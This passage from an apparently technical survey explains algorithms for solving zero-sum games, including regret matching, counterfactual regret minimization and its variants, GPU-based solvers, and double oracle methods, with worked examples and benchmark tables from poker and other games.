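column regret = Σ *u*(*x*(*t*), *y*(*t*)) − min over *y*′ of Σ *u*(*x*(*t*), *y*′)

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs from actual play. Because *u* is linear in each strategy, the sum of *u*(*x*′, *y*(*t*)) over all rounds equals *T* times *u*(*x*′, *ȳ*), where *ȳ* is the column player's average strategy. The same holds for the row player's average, *x̄*. Dividing by *T* therefore gives

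(row regret + column regret)/*T* = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*′, *ȳ*) − min over *y*′ of *u*(*x̄*, *y*′) = gap(*x̄*, *ȳ*).

If both players' average regrets are at most ε, the gap of their average strategies is at most 2ε. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) add in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that the sum of the two regrets is never negative, because the gap is never negative, although one player's regret can be negative. In a general-sum game, the payoffs from actual play do not cancel, so the argument fails.

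### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published the most widely used rule, regret matching, in 2000. For every action, each player keeps a running total of what they would have earned so far by always playing that action, minus what they did earn. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player can use any strategy, such as the uniform one.

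In the running example, both players start with uniform play. Its expected payoff is 0, so the row payoffs computed earlier, 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3, are also the row player's regrets. Dividing the positive regrets by their sum, 5/3, gives the row player's next strategy, (4/5, 1/5, 0). The column player's regrets are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, so the column player's next strategy is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

| Round | Row player | Column player | Gap of this round's strategies | Gap of the averages so far |
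|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |

After two rounds the average strategies are (17/30, 8/30, 5/30) and (5/12, 5/12, 2/12). The best row against the column player's average earns 7/6, and the best column against the row player's average limits the row player to −19/30, so the gap is 7/6 − (−19/30) = 1.8. The largest regret total is 49/30 for the row player and 59/30 for the column player, and their sum divided by the two rounds is also 1.8.

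In the third round, each player chooses a single action. The gap of that round's strategies is back at 2, while the gap of the averages has dropped to 1.2. The solver returns the averages because the strategies of individual rounds can circle an equilibrium forever, even in rock-paper-scissors.

A geometric argument shows that regret matching keeps regret small. The regrets of a single round, weighted by the player's strategy, sum to zero because the player earns the weighted average of the action payoffs. The strategy is proportional to the positive totals, so the vector of new regrets is perpendicular to the vector of positive totals. In round 2, for example, the positive totals are (4/3, 1/3), the new regrets of those two rows are (0.3, −1.2), and 4/3 × 0.3 − 1/3 × 1.2 = 0. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the vector of positive totals grows by at most the squared length of the new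 regrets. With *n* actions and payoffs that span a range Δ, this growth is at most *n*Δ² per round, so after *T* rounds the total regret is at most Δ√(*nT*).

Average regret therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√*T*, and each further digit of guaranteed accuracy requires a hundred times as many rounds. In the running example, with three actions and a range of 6, the bound on the gap is about 20.8/√*T*, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would take 4.3 million rounds.

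### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set in a game tree.

The copies need payoffs that belong to a single information set. The counterfactual value of action *a* at information set *I* is

*v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ over nodes *h* in *I* of π(*h*) · *u*(*h*, *a*).

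Here π(*h*) is the product of the probabilities with which chance and the opponent take the actions on the path to *h*, and *u*(*h*, *a*) is the player's expected payoff if the player takes *a* at *h* and both players then follow their current strategies. Because π(*h*) omits the player's own probabilities, the value measures what *a* would be worth if the player were trying to reach *I*.

In one example from Kuhn poker, both players choose uniformly at random, and player 1 holds the queen, has checked and now faces a bet. Player 2 holds the jack or the king, so player 1 could be at either of two nodes. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so each node has weight 1/12. Folding loses one chip at either node, which gives a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, which gives 0. The even mixture is worth −1/12,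 so the regret is −1/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling, and in the next round player 1 always calls with the queen. In equilibrium the queen calls between one third and two thirds of the time, so later rounds have to correct this.

Small regret at every information set implies small regret in the whole game. The difference in expected payoff between any alternative strategy and the current one is a sum with one term per information set. Each term is the probability that the alternative's own choices lead towards that set, times the counterfactual value that its choice there gains over the current mixture. Summed over all rounds, each term is at most this probability times the local regret. Since the probability is between 0 and 1, a player's regret in the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive local regrets, so the copies can work independently.

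The method fits in a few lines. *R* holds the regret totals, *S* the sums for the average strategy, *p* the action probabilities and *x* the sequence weights.

```
set R[I,a] = 0 and S[I,a] = 0 for all information sets I and actions a
repeat T times:
    for each player, for each of the player's information sets I, from the root down:
        p[I,a] = max(R[I,a], 0) / (sum over actions b of max(R[I,b], 0))
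                 (uniform if the sum is 0)
        x[I,a] = x[sequence leading to I] * p[I,a]      (empty sequence: 1)
    for each player:
        u = the player's payoff matrix times the opponent's x
        for each of the player's information sets I, from the leaves up:
            q[I,a] = u[I,a] + sum of V[J] over the player's next
                              information sets J after taking a at I
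            V[I]   = sum over a of p[I,a] * q[I,a]
            R[I,a] = R[I,a] + q[I,a] - V[I]
            S[I,a] = S[I,a] + x[I,a]
return S[I,a] / (sum over b of S[I,b]) as the probability of a at I
```

This is the sequence-form version, which Kim and Sandholm (2026) describe in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. The original version traverses the game tree node by node and produces the same strategies, but is usually slower.

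*S* adds up sequence weights because a plain average of action probabilities would be wrong. Suppose a player reaches an information set with probability 0.9 in one round and never takes action *a* there, then reaches it with probability 0.1 in the next round and always takes *a*. The correct average plays *a* with probability 0.1, but the plain average would give 0.5.

The original version of CFR stores two numbers per action at each information set, so its memory grows linearly with the number of sequences. It can need much less memory than a linear program that stores the payoff matrix. For the single line of Texas hold'em betting discussed earlier, the matrix has 1,624,350 nonzero entries, while *R* and *S* together have 5,304. A program that computes the payoffs from the rules of the game doesn't have to store the matrix, but it still has to visit the leaves in every round unless it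 exploits some structure in the payoffs.

If a player has *N* information sets with at most *k* actions at each, the regret in the whole game is at most *N*Δ√*k*√*T*, a bound that Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024) restate in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*. For Kuhn poker, it limits the gap after 1,000 rounds to about 2.1, which is useless because nobody can lose more than two chips. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, measured an exploitability of 0.0132 after the same number of rounds, or a gap of about 0.026. The bound is about eighty times the measured gap even in this tiny game, so it is no basis for choosing the number of rounds. A solver should instead compute the gap periodically and stop when it is small enough.

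### CFR+, discounted CFR and predictive CFR+

Few people run the original rule today. Its main successors use the same loop but update the regret totals differently. In the table, *R* is an action's regret total, *r* is its regret in the latest round, and *t* is the round number.

| Method | New regret total | Next strategy is proportional to the positive part of | Weight of round *t* in the average |
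|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | *R* + *r* | the new total | 1 |
| CFR+ | max(*R* + *r*, 0) | the new total | *t* |
| Discounted CFR | *dR* + *r* | the new total | *t*² |
| Predictive CFR+ | max(*R* + *r*, 0) | the new total + *r* | *t*² |

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ (2014) resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. Under the original rule, an action that did badly early on can build up a large negative total, and even if circumstances change, the player won't try it again until that total rises above zero. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average, because the first strategies are crude. In practice it converges about ten times faster than CFR, and in 2015 researchers used it to compute an essentially exact solution of two-player limit Texas hold'em.

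Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's discounted CFR (2019) reduces the influence of early rounds by multiplying both positive and negative regret totals by a factor *d*. After *t* rounds, *d* is *t*^α/(*t*^α + 1) for a positive total and *t*^β/(*t*^β + 1) for a negative one. A third parameter, γ, gives round *t* a weight proportional to *t*^γ in the average strategy. The recommended values are α = 1.5, β = 0 and γ = 2, so negative totals halve every round while positive ones soon barely shrink. Discounted CFR has a worst-case bound weaker than CFR's by a constant factor, but it is much faster in practice.

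*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) introduces Predictive CFR+, which uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. In effect, it counts the latest regret twice when choosing a strategy but only once in the stored total. The regret bound shrinks as the forecast error falls, and the forecast is good late in a run because the opponent's strategy then changes little from one round to the next.

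In the running example, the differences after three rounds are the same under all four rules. The column player played column 2 in round 3 and plays it again in round 4.

| Rule | Numbers behind rows 1 and 2 | Row player's strategy in round 4 | Payoff in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 1.63 and 1.13 | (0.59, 0.41, 0) | −0.18 |
| With totals reset at zero | 1.63 and 2.00 | (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.10 |
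| Discounted | 0.71 and 1.48 | (0.32, 0.68, 0) | 0.35 |
| Predictive, with totals reset at zero | 1.63 and 4.00 | (0.29, 0.71, 0) | 0.42 |

Row 2 is the best response to column 2, and each modification moves the row player towards it faster. A single round does not measure long-run speed. The equilibrium strategy is (3/7, 4/7, 0), and the last two rules overshoot it.

In CFR+ and its successors, the players also update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy within the same round. Li and Huang compared alternating and simultaneous updates for four rules on twelve games. Alternating updates gave lower exploitability in 44 of 48 cases after the same number of rounds, and in 41 after adjusting for computation, since an alternating round takes about twice as much work in their implementation.

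### Poker and the rest

Farina and colleagues tested predictive CFR+ against CFR+, discounted CFR and its linear variant on 18 games, and the best algorithm depended on the kind of game. On a pursuit game and on Battleship, in which players hide ships on a grid and shoot at each other's, predictive CFR+ had a gap three to six orders of magnitude smaller than its rivals' after 500 rounds, and about ten orders of magnitude smaller after 2,000. On Goofspiel its gap was 3 to 10 times smaller. On Liar's Dice it performed as well as discounted CFR.

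The exceptions were two poker games, Leduc hold'em and a final betting round from a match that the poker program Libratus played against professionals. Discounted CFR was fastest in both, and predictive CFR+ was no better than CFR+ in the Libratus endgame. Predictive CFR+ still did better in Kuhn poker, which is much shallower. Outside poker, discounted CFR was often slower than CFR+, so a ranking based on poker alone would have been wrong for most other games.

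Forecast accuracy explains much of this pattern. The prediction error quickly became extremely small on Battleship and the pursuit game. It was around 10⁻⁵ on Goofspiel and around 10⁻³ in the poker endgame, where prediction gave no advantage.

Measurements from *GPU-CFR* qualify the result. The table gives exploitability after 1,000 rounds, which is comparable only within a row.

| Game | Discounted, alternating | Predictive, alternating | Discounted, simultaneous | Predictive, simultaneous |
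|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 0.00082 | 0.00000022 | 0.0091 | 0.0017 |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 0.00044 | 0.00037 | 0.015 | 0.0021 |
| Hold'em, last betting round | 0.000085 | 0.00055 | 0.0042 | 0.00091 |
| Hold'em, from the third betting round | 0.00027 | 0.00099 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |

Discounting outperforms prediction by a factor of four to six on both hold'em games when updates alternate. Prediction does better on both when updates are simultaneous, and it leads on eleven of the twelve games in that setting, compared with six under alternating updates. The poker exception therefore applies only to alternating solvers, but these matter more in practice because alternation gives better results for every entry in the table.

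### Forgetting almost everything

Discounted CFR holds its three parameters fixed. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm change them steadily over a run of *n* rounds:

α = 1 + 3*t*/*n*, β = −1 − 2*t*/*n*, γ = 30 − 5*t*/*n*.

The new schedule sets γ strikingly high. With the usual value of 2, a round halfway through the run has a quarter of the last round's weight in the average. Under the new schedule it has about a hundred-millionth, and the last tenth of the run carries more than nine tenths of the total weight. For predictive CFR+, the schedule changes only γ. The user has to fix *n* in advance, which the original methods did not require.

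Zhang and colleagues designed the schedules on three small games and ran them unchanged on 17, usually for 1,000 rounds. On their ten main test games, predictive CFR+ with the schedule reached an exploitability that was on average 12.5 orders of magnitude below that of the best of four earlier methods. The new schedules take fewer than 15 lines of code, while one of the earlier methods used a discounting policy trained for 24 hours on 200 processor cores.

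A user who wants only three correct digits gains far less than that average suggests. In games such as Battleship and four-sided Liar's Dice, the error keeps falling exponentially, so a modest change in the rate produces an enormous ratio between the errors by round 1,000. Which algorithm is better also still depends on the game. On Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it and six-sided Liar's Dice, the scheduled version of discounted CFR was more than ten times as accurate as the scheduled predictive one. Zhang and colleagues recommend the discounted version for large poker games and the predictive one for everything else.

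The worst-case bound, however, is about ten times weaker for the schedule than for γ = 2, because it contains the factor γ + 1, taken at the largest γ of the run. The schedule helps only if late strategies are good by themselves, as they evidently are in these games.

### Why methods with better bounds were slower

Two methods older than CFR, Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox (2004) and Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique (2005), guarantee a gap proportional to 1/*T*, which shrinks faster than CFR's 1/√*T*. Under these guarantees, they need ten times as many rounds for ten times the accuracy, while CFR may need a hundred times as many. In practice, however, CFR and its variants have usually performed better on large games.

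A player's best response can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in the opponent's strategy, which makes the gap awkward to minimize. The excessive gap technique makes responses change smoothly by adding a penalty that favours mixing to each player's best-response problem. Without penalties, the best-response values satisfy max *u*(*x*′, *y*) ≥ min *u*(*x*, *y*′) for any pair of strategies. The penalties lower the left side and raise the right side, and large enough penalties reverse the inequality. The technique then alternates between reducing the penalties and adjusting the strategies to keep the inequality reversed. While it stays reversed, the true gap is at most the sum of the largest possible penalties, which can shrink in proportion to 1/*T*.

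The bound for CFR describes its worst case, and most games are far from it, which partly explains the technique's slower performance. This cannot be the full explanation, because the worst case does occur. On the three-by-three game with rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1), predictive regret matching with totals reset at zero converges at about 1/√*T*.

Step size appears to matter more. The methods with 1/*T* guarantees take small, smooth steps, whose size the user must set to suit the scale of the payoffs. Regret matching has no such parameter. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 multiplies all regrets by 100 and leaves the strategies unchanged. In a game tree this holds separately at every information set, so regret matching learns as quickly at a set that the opponent and chance rarely reach, where all counterfactual values are tiny, as at one near the root. An earlier variant of regret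 matching that enforced smooth steps had the 1/*T* guarantee but was slower in practice.

Farina and colleagues had already shown that regret matching and its reset version are equivalent to two standard optimization methods applied to an auxiliary problem in which the step size cancels out. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm used a related view to combine the guarantee with the speed. In their analysis, the length of the vector of regret totals acts as the inverse of a step size. Prediction can shorten this vector, so the steps grow, the player's strategy becomes unstable and the opponent's forecasts get worse. Their rule, IREG-PRM+, prevents this by subtracting the same number from every predicted total, chosen so that prediction leaves the vector's length unchanged. In each round, both players also compute tentative strategies first and use the payoffs of those strategies as the forecast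 for the real update.

The new rule needs no parameters and guarantees that the gap for the average strategies shrinks at least as fast as 1/*T* in every zero-sum matrix game. For game trees, the proof requires an equilibrium in which the players' strategies reach every decision point, and the constant in the bound can be large if they rarely reach some of them. The rule matched or beat predictive CFR+ in most of the six games tested, but no method was best in every game, and each round of the new rule takes longer to compute.

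The same experiments included an ordinary gradient method that sets its step size by how wrong its past forecasts were. It performed about as well as the new regret rule, which is good evidence that CFR's advantage came from well-chosen step sizes rather than anything specific to regrets.

In many of these tests, the strategies of the latest round also converged, and faster than the averages. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, proved that under IREG-PRM+ the latest strategies approach a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. The length of the regret vector never falls and has a finite limit, so the step size converges. If the equilibrium is unique and the limiting step size is small enough, each round near the equilibrium shrinks the error by a constant factor that a formula predicts. All 184 random games in which Li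 and Huang could measure the limit met the step-size condition, and the typical prediction was accurate to three decimals. No comparable theorem covers game trees, so a user who wants to return the last strategy for one should compute its gap first.

Their analysis also gives a way to track the gap without measuring it exactly after every round. Near the equilibrium, the squared length grows each round by an amount within constant factors of the squared gap, and the solver already computes that length. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, the corresponding quantity followed the gap closely. Using it to decide when to measure the gap exactly required 126 times fewer best-response computations on Kuhn and 64 times fewer on Leduc than measuring after every round.

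### Sampling part of the tree

A full round of CFR visits the whole game tree, which may take hours in a large game. Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, visits a random part of the tree and estimates the counterfactual values from it.

In external sampling, the program draws the actions of chance and the opponent at random and tries all actions of the player whose regrets it is updating. In Kuhn poker, it would deal one pair of cards instead of going through all six. The program then reaches each node with the probability π(*h*) that weights it in the counterfactual value, so the sampled payoffs are correct on average without any adjustment. Outcome sampling follows a single path from the root to a leaf and divides the payoff by the probability of drawing that path. This takes even less computation, but an unlikely path produces a very large number, so the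 estimates are noisier.

Sampling makes each round less accurate but allows many more rounds in the same time. It suits games too large for even a few full passes, and users who need a reasonable strategy soon. It is a poor way to reach high precision, because the noise shrinks slowly. Resetting negative regret totals to zero also works poorly with noisy estimates, because it discards errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. Libratus used Monte Carlo CFR to compute its strategy in advance, typically on 196 machines. When the tables of regrets are too large to store, deep CFR and related methods replace them with neural networks, and the guarantees then depend on how well the networks fit the regrets.

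### Running CFR on graphics processors

The information sets at one depth of the tree do not depend on each other, so a computer can update them in parallel. The program that solved limit hold'em did this with ordinary processors. It cut the game after the second betting round and gave the pieces to separate machines, which exchanged probabilities and values with a central machine in every iteration.

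Kim and Sandholm rewrote each step of CFR as an operation on sparse matrices, with one matrix for each level of a player's decision tree, and ran it on a GPU. Compared with the C++ version in the OpenSpiel library, their code was 360 times slower on Kuhn poker, where starting GPU operations takes much longer than the arithmetic. It was 1.9 times slower on Leduc hold'em and 1.5 times faster on Liar's Dice. On a Battleship game with 52 million nodes, it was about 4,100 times faster according to the results table, although the introduction gives a maximum speedup of 3,413 times.

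OpenSpiel favours readable code, so it is an easy opponent. The measurements in *GPU-CFR* include LiteEFG, a fast solver that uses one processor thread. The times are in milliseconds per round:

| Game | LiteEFG, one thread | Kim and Sandholm, GPU | GPU-CFR, eight processor threads | GPU-CFR, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.008 | 9.06 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Leduc hold'em | 1.23 | 12.86 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
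| Liar's Dice | 102.88 | 16.55 | 4.38 | 0.56 |
| Hold'em, from the third betting round | 102.16 | 11.89 | 5.36 | 0.40 |
| Battleship | 80.95 | 14.39 | 3.14 | 0.38 |

Only the numbers change between rounds, so GPU-CFR walks the tree once and writes it into flat arrays, with the chance probabilities already multiplied into the payoffs. Each round is then a fixed list of 64 to 152 operations, which the GPU records once and replays with a single command. Over eight games, this was 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's code on the same type of GPU. Much of the gain comes from the arrays, as the column for ordinary processors shows. For Kuhn poker, LiteEFG on one thread is still the fastest.

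Speed per round can mislead when solvers do different things in a round. On one full-size Libratus endgame with 36 million states, GPU-CFR completed 200 rounds 870 times faster than LiteEFG, but its exploitability was 77 chips against LiteEFG's 12. GPU-CFR needed 1,000 rounds and 14 seconds to reach 11 chips, while LiteEFG took 2,771 seconds to reach 12, so GPU-CFR was about 200 times faster at similar exploitability. Kim and Sandholm's code was slightly faster than GPU-CFR on this game, where the fixed schedule saves little because almost every node in the tree is a leaf.

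This speed requires a lot of memory. The arrays cover every node of the tree and take about 570 bytes per node in the largest game of the main test suite, so a tree of 100 million nodes would need about 57 gigabytes. The original node-by-node version of CFR can run with only two stored numbers per sequence. A GPU with enough memory for the tree can run the same rounds much faster, but the largest games still require sampling or a solver that generates the tree as it goes.

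## Solving a zero-sum game by adding best responses step by step

Linear programming and CFR both work on the whole game, even if an equilibrium needs only a few strategies. Double oracle starts with a tiny restricted game and enlarges it only when a best response from the full game does better than the strategies already included.

### The double oracle loop

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the method in 2003 in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, where they used it to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. The robot has too many routes to list, but finding the best one against a known mixture of sensor placements is easy. The program averages the costs of the placements, weighted by their probabilities, and then finds the lowest-cost route with a standard shortest-path algorithm. Researchers call a procedure that returns a best response an oracle,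 and this method uses one for each player.

The loop starts from any row and any column of the game:

1. Solve the restricted game exactly, for example with a linear program. Call its equilibrium strategies *x* and *y*.
2. Find the row of the full game that earns the most against *y*.
3. Find the column of the full game that holds *x* to the lowest payoff.
4. If the payoffs found in steps 2 and 3 are equal, or closer than a chosen tolerance, return *x* and *y*. Otherwise add the new row and column to the restricted game and repeat.

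The payoffs from steps 2 and 3 are the familiar upper and lower bounds on the value, and their difference is the Nash gap of *x* and *y*, so the stopping test requires no extra computation. The running example takes three iterations from row 1 and column 1:

| Iteration | Restricted game | Its value | Best row in the full game | Best column in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1, column 1 | 3 | Row 1, worth 3 | Column 2, worth −1 |
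| 2 | Row 1, columns 1 and 2 | −1 | Row 2, worth 1 | Column 2, worth −1 |
| 3 | Rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 2 | 1/7 | Rows 1 and 2, worth 1/7 | Columns 1 and 2, worth 1/7 |

In the third iteration, the restricted equilibrium is (3/7, 4/7) against (2/7, 5/7), the same solution that the linear program found earlier. Row 3 and column 3 never enter the restricted game, although the oracles check them in every iteration. If the loop had started from row 3 and column 3, it would have ended with the whole game, because the equilibrium requires the other two rows and columns and the loop never removes a strategy.

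Each best-response payoff remains a valid bound on the value of the full game for the rest of the run. A solver should therefore keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound so far, together with the strategies that produced them. Those two strategies may come from different iterations, and their Nash gap is exactly the difference between the two bounds. The value of the restricted game is not a bound, since a new column can only lower it and a new row can only raise it. Here it goes from 3 to −1 to 1/7.

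The loop always ends in an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose both best responses already belong to the restricted game, whose value is *w*. Since *x* and *y* are an equilibrium of that game, no row in it gives the row player more than *w* against *y*, and no column in it gives the row player less than *w* when she plays *x*. The upper bound is therefore at most *w* and the lower bound at least *w*. An upper bound cannot lie below a lower bound, so both equal *w* and the loop stops. Every other iteration adds at least one new row or column, and the game has finitely many, so the loop must eventually stop.

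With *m* rows and *n* columns, a run that starts with one row and one column therefore makes at most *m* + *n* − 2 additions. *CAP-DO* (2026), which starts from strategies proposed by a trained model, uses the same argument for any nonempty starting sets. So a user can start with strategies that experts recommend and keep the guarantee.

The argument assumes that the solver finds exact equilibria of the restricted games. If both best responses are already present and the bounds still differ, the solver needs a more accurate solution to the restricted game before it adds any strategies.

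### The same idea in linear programming

In the row player's linear program, step 3 is constraint generation, which looks for the missing column constraint that the current solution violates most. Step 2 is column generation, which looks for the missing row probability that would improve the objective fastest. In the first iteration of the example, *x*₁ = 1 and *v* = 3, so column 2's constraint, −*x*₁ ≥ *v*, is violated by 4. In the second iteration, *v* = −1 and row 2 earns 1 against column 2, so making *x*₂ positive raises the objective.

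If one player has few strategies, the program can include all of them and generate only the other player's. McMahan and colleagues call this the single oracle algorithm and derive it from Benders decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting up large optimization problems. The single oracle algorithm works well when the opponent places one sensor in a handful of possible positions. But two sensors and 100 positions give 4,950 placements, and on their largest map each placement needs its own list of nearly a million costs. The double oracle version stores only the placements it has generated.

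### Why whole strategies are a poor unit in a tree

Double oracle works unchanged on a game tree if each pure strategy is treated as one row or column, but the number of strategies it could add is then exponential in the size of the tree.

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *XDO* with two games of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Player 1 chooses one of the games, player 2 sees the choice, and they play that game once. A pure strategy for player 2 specifies a move for each game, such as "rock in the first, paper in the second", so there are nine. Three of them are enough for an equilibrium, because player 2 can choose rock, paper or scissors at random and use the same move in whichever game comes up. Yet double oracle added all nine in 122 of 150 runs from random starts.

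In the restricted game, players can only mix complete plans. If player 2 has discovered "rock, rock" and "paper, paper", the combination "rock, paper" still counts as a new strategy, even though both parts are already known.

The restricted game may grow large even if the strategies to add are chosen perfectly. Suppose that chance picks one of *k* games with *n* actions each, and that each game requires its own mixture of actions. An equilibrium strategy then has *k*(*n* − 1) independent probabilities. A mixture of *s* pure strategies has only *s* − 1 independent weights, so matching the equilibrium strategy generally takes *k*(*n* − 1) + 1 pure strategies.

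### Adding sequences instead

*An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) instead adds sequences of a player's own actions. Its algorithm generalizes a 1992 method by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, which used a compact description for one player and added the other player's strategies as constraints. In the new version, each player has a list of allowed sequences, and these lists determine the nodes and information sets of the restricted game. The algorithm solves the sequence-form linear program on this smaller tree, where players can recombine allowed actions freely.

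Sequences create two difficulties that whole strategies do not. The restricted solution does not specify what to do at information sets outside the restricted game, which a best response in the full game may reach. The restricted game can also reach a node where the player to move has no allowed action. A small tree, simplified from their example, shows both difficulties. Player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 chooses x or y without seeing that choice. After A and y, player 1 learns that player 2 chose y and moves again. The numbers are player 1's payoffs.

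| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Player 1 chooses E (−2) or F (1) |
| B | −1 | 2 |

A default strategy addresses the first difficulty by fixing one action at every information set outside the restricted game. It takes no memory if a rule defines it, such as "play the first legal action". Here the defaults are A and E for player 1 and x for player 2.

The second arises immediately. Player 1's best response to x is A, and player 2's best response to A followed by E is y. With only A and y allowed, play reaches the node where player 1 chooses between E and F, but neither is allowed yet. The algorithm treats this node as a temporary leaf. Its payoff is what the player to move would get by following the default strategy from there while the opponent responds optimally, which is −2 here.

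| Expansion | New for player 1 | New for player 2 | Restricted value | Player 1's best response earns | Player 2's best response concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | y | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | B | – | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | – | x | 2/7 | 11/7 | 2/7 |
| 4 | F after A and y | – | 5/4 | 5/4 | 5/4 |

After the third expansion, player 1 plays A with probability 3/7 and player 2 plays x with probability 4/7. The search in the full tree then finds that player 1 would earn 11/7 by playing A and then F. Adding F turns the temporary leaf into an ordinary node. The next solution passes the stopping test, so the algorithm stops without ever adding action E to the restricted game.

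The temporary payoff has to be pessimistic for the player who moves at the leaf, so that this player's best response can add a better continuation if one exists. If F paid −3 instead of 1, the algorithm would correctly stop at the value 2/7 after the third expansion, with neither E nor F in the restricted game. But if the temporary leaf had a payoff of 0, the restricted game would have the value 4/5, with A at probability 3/5 and x at 2/5. Player 1's best response would then be B, and player 2's would be y, which holds player 1 to −2/5 in the full tree. Both actions are already allowed, so the algorithm would have nothing to add and could end with the wrong value.

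The algorithm also may not be able to add a newly found sequence to the restricted game immediately. Suppose that player 1's best response is to raise and then call a re-raise, and that re-raising is player 2's default but not yet an allowed action. The algorithm adds the raise at once, but adds the call only after player 2 is allowed to re-raise. Each expansion adds unknowns and constraints to the linear programs, and the solver also has to update existing constraints whose sequences now have continuations.

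### Searching for a best response

The best-response search goes through the full tree depth-first with the opponent's strategy fixed. At the opponent's nodes and at chance nodes, it sums the actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. At an information set of the searching player, it must choose one action for all the nodes in the set, so it sums each action's value over those nodes and keeps the action with the highest total.

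Shortcuts save most of the work. One is to skip every branch that the opponent plays with probability zero. There are many such branches, because the opponent uses a restricted strategy where one exists and a single default action everywhere else. Another is to use the stored payoff at any temporary leaf where the opponent is to move, since that payoff already assumes the opponent's default and the searching player's best reply to it.

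The third is to skip branches that cannot change which action is chosen. Suppose payoffs run from −1 to 1 and a node must be worth at least 0.5 for the action leading to it to be chosen. At that node, the opponent plays one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The second action can contribute at most 0.1, so the first must contribute at least 0.4. If it contributes only 0.2, the search rejects the node without examining the second action. Bošanský and colleagues examine likely branches first because they settle such comparisons soonest. Within an information set, the search also drops an action once its value can no longer reach that of the best action so far.

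The algorithm can solve the linear program for one player's strategy and compute the other player's best response to it as a single step, so an iteration can add a best response for either one player or both. The simplest policy is to add one for both players each time, and another is to alternate between them. A third is to add one for the player whose best-response bound is further from the current restricted value. After the third expansion in the example, player 1's bound of 11/7 is 9/7 away from the restricted value, while player 2's bound equals it, so player 1 would be next under this policy. All three policies reach an equilibrium, provided the algorithm checks the other player before it stops.

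The proof follows the one for matrix games. A best response can beat the value of the restricted game only by leaving that game at some node inside it, which gives the algorithm a sequence to add. The number of expansions is therefore at most the number of sequences, which grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

McAleer and colleagues' XDO algorithm instead adds individual actions to the restricted game, allowing an action at an information set once it appears there in any earlier best response. It usually solves the restricted games by regret minimization. Because a best response in XDO specifies an action at each of the player's information sets, one iteration can add actions in many parts of the tree. If chance picks one of *k* identical guessing games with *n* actions, XDO needs 2*n* iterations however large *k* is. However, its restricted game is larger, since it includes actions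 in places that the sequence-form algorithm would not yet have reached.

### Games that take exponentially many iterations

The original double oracle has no such guarantee on game trees, and for two decades nobody had proved how many iterations it could need in the worst case. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games with about *k* states on which it needs about 2 to the power *k* iterations. In most of these games, different histories can lead to the same state, so the game's description is far smaller than its tree.

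The first example is a generalized matching pennies game. Player 1 writes down a string of *k* bits, and player 2 wins only by guessing the exact string. The only equilibrium plays all 2ᵏ strings with equal probability, so double oracle has to add every one of them. An approximate solution is easy to find, though, so the example is a weak objection to the method. Once both players have the same *t* strings, player 2 guesses correctly with probability 1/*t*. With payoffs of 1 and −1, player 1 could gain only 2/*t* by using a new string, and player 2 could gain nothing. Reaching a Nash gap of 0.01 takes 200 strings per player, even if *k* is 30 and the exact equilibrium needs more than a billion.

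The bigger-number game has neither a large-support equilibrium nor an easy approximation. Each player secretly picks a number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. If the numbers are equal, both players score 0. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 2 if the difference is exactly one, and 1 if it is more. With three bits (k = 3), the numbers run from 0 to 7, and the only equilibrium is for both players to pick 7, since a player who picks 7 never loses.

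Suppose both players start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2, while any larger number wins only 1. Both players add 1 to their strategy sets, and since 1 beats 0, the new restricted equilibrium is for both to play 1. The best response to that is 2, and so on.

| Iteration | Numbers in the restricted game | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
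| 2 | 0–1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0–2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0–3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0–5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0–6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
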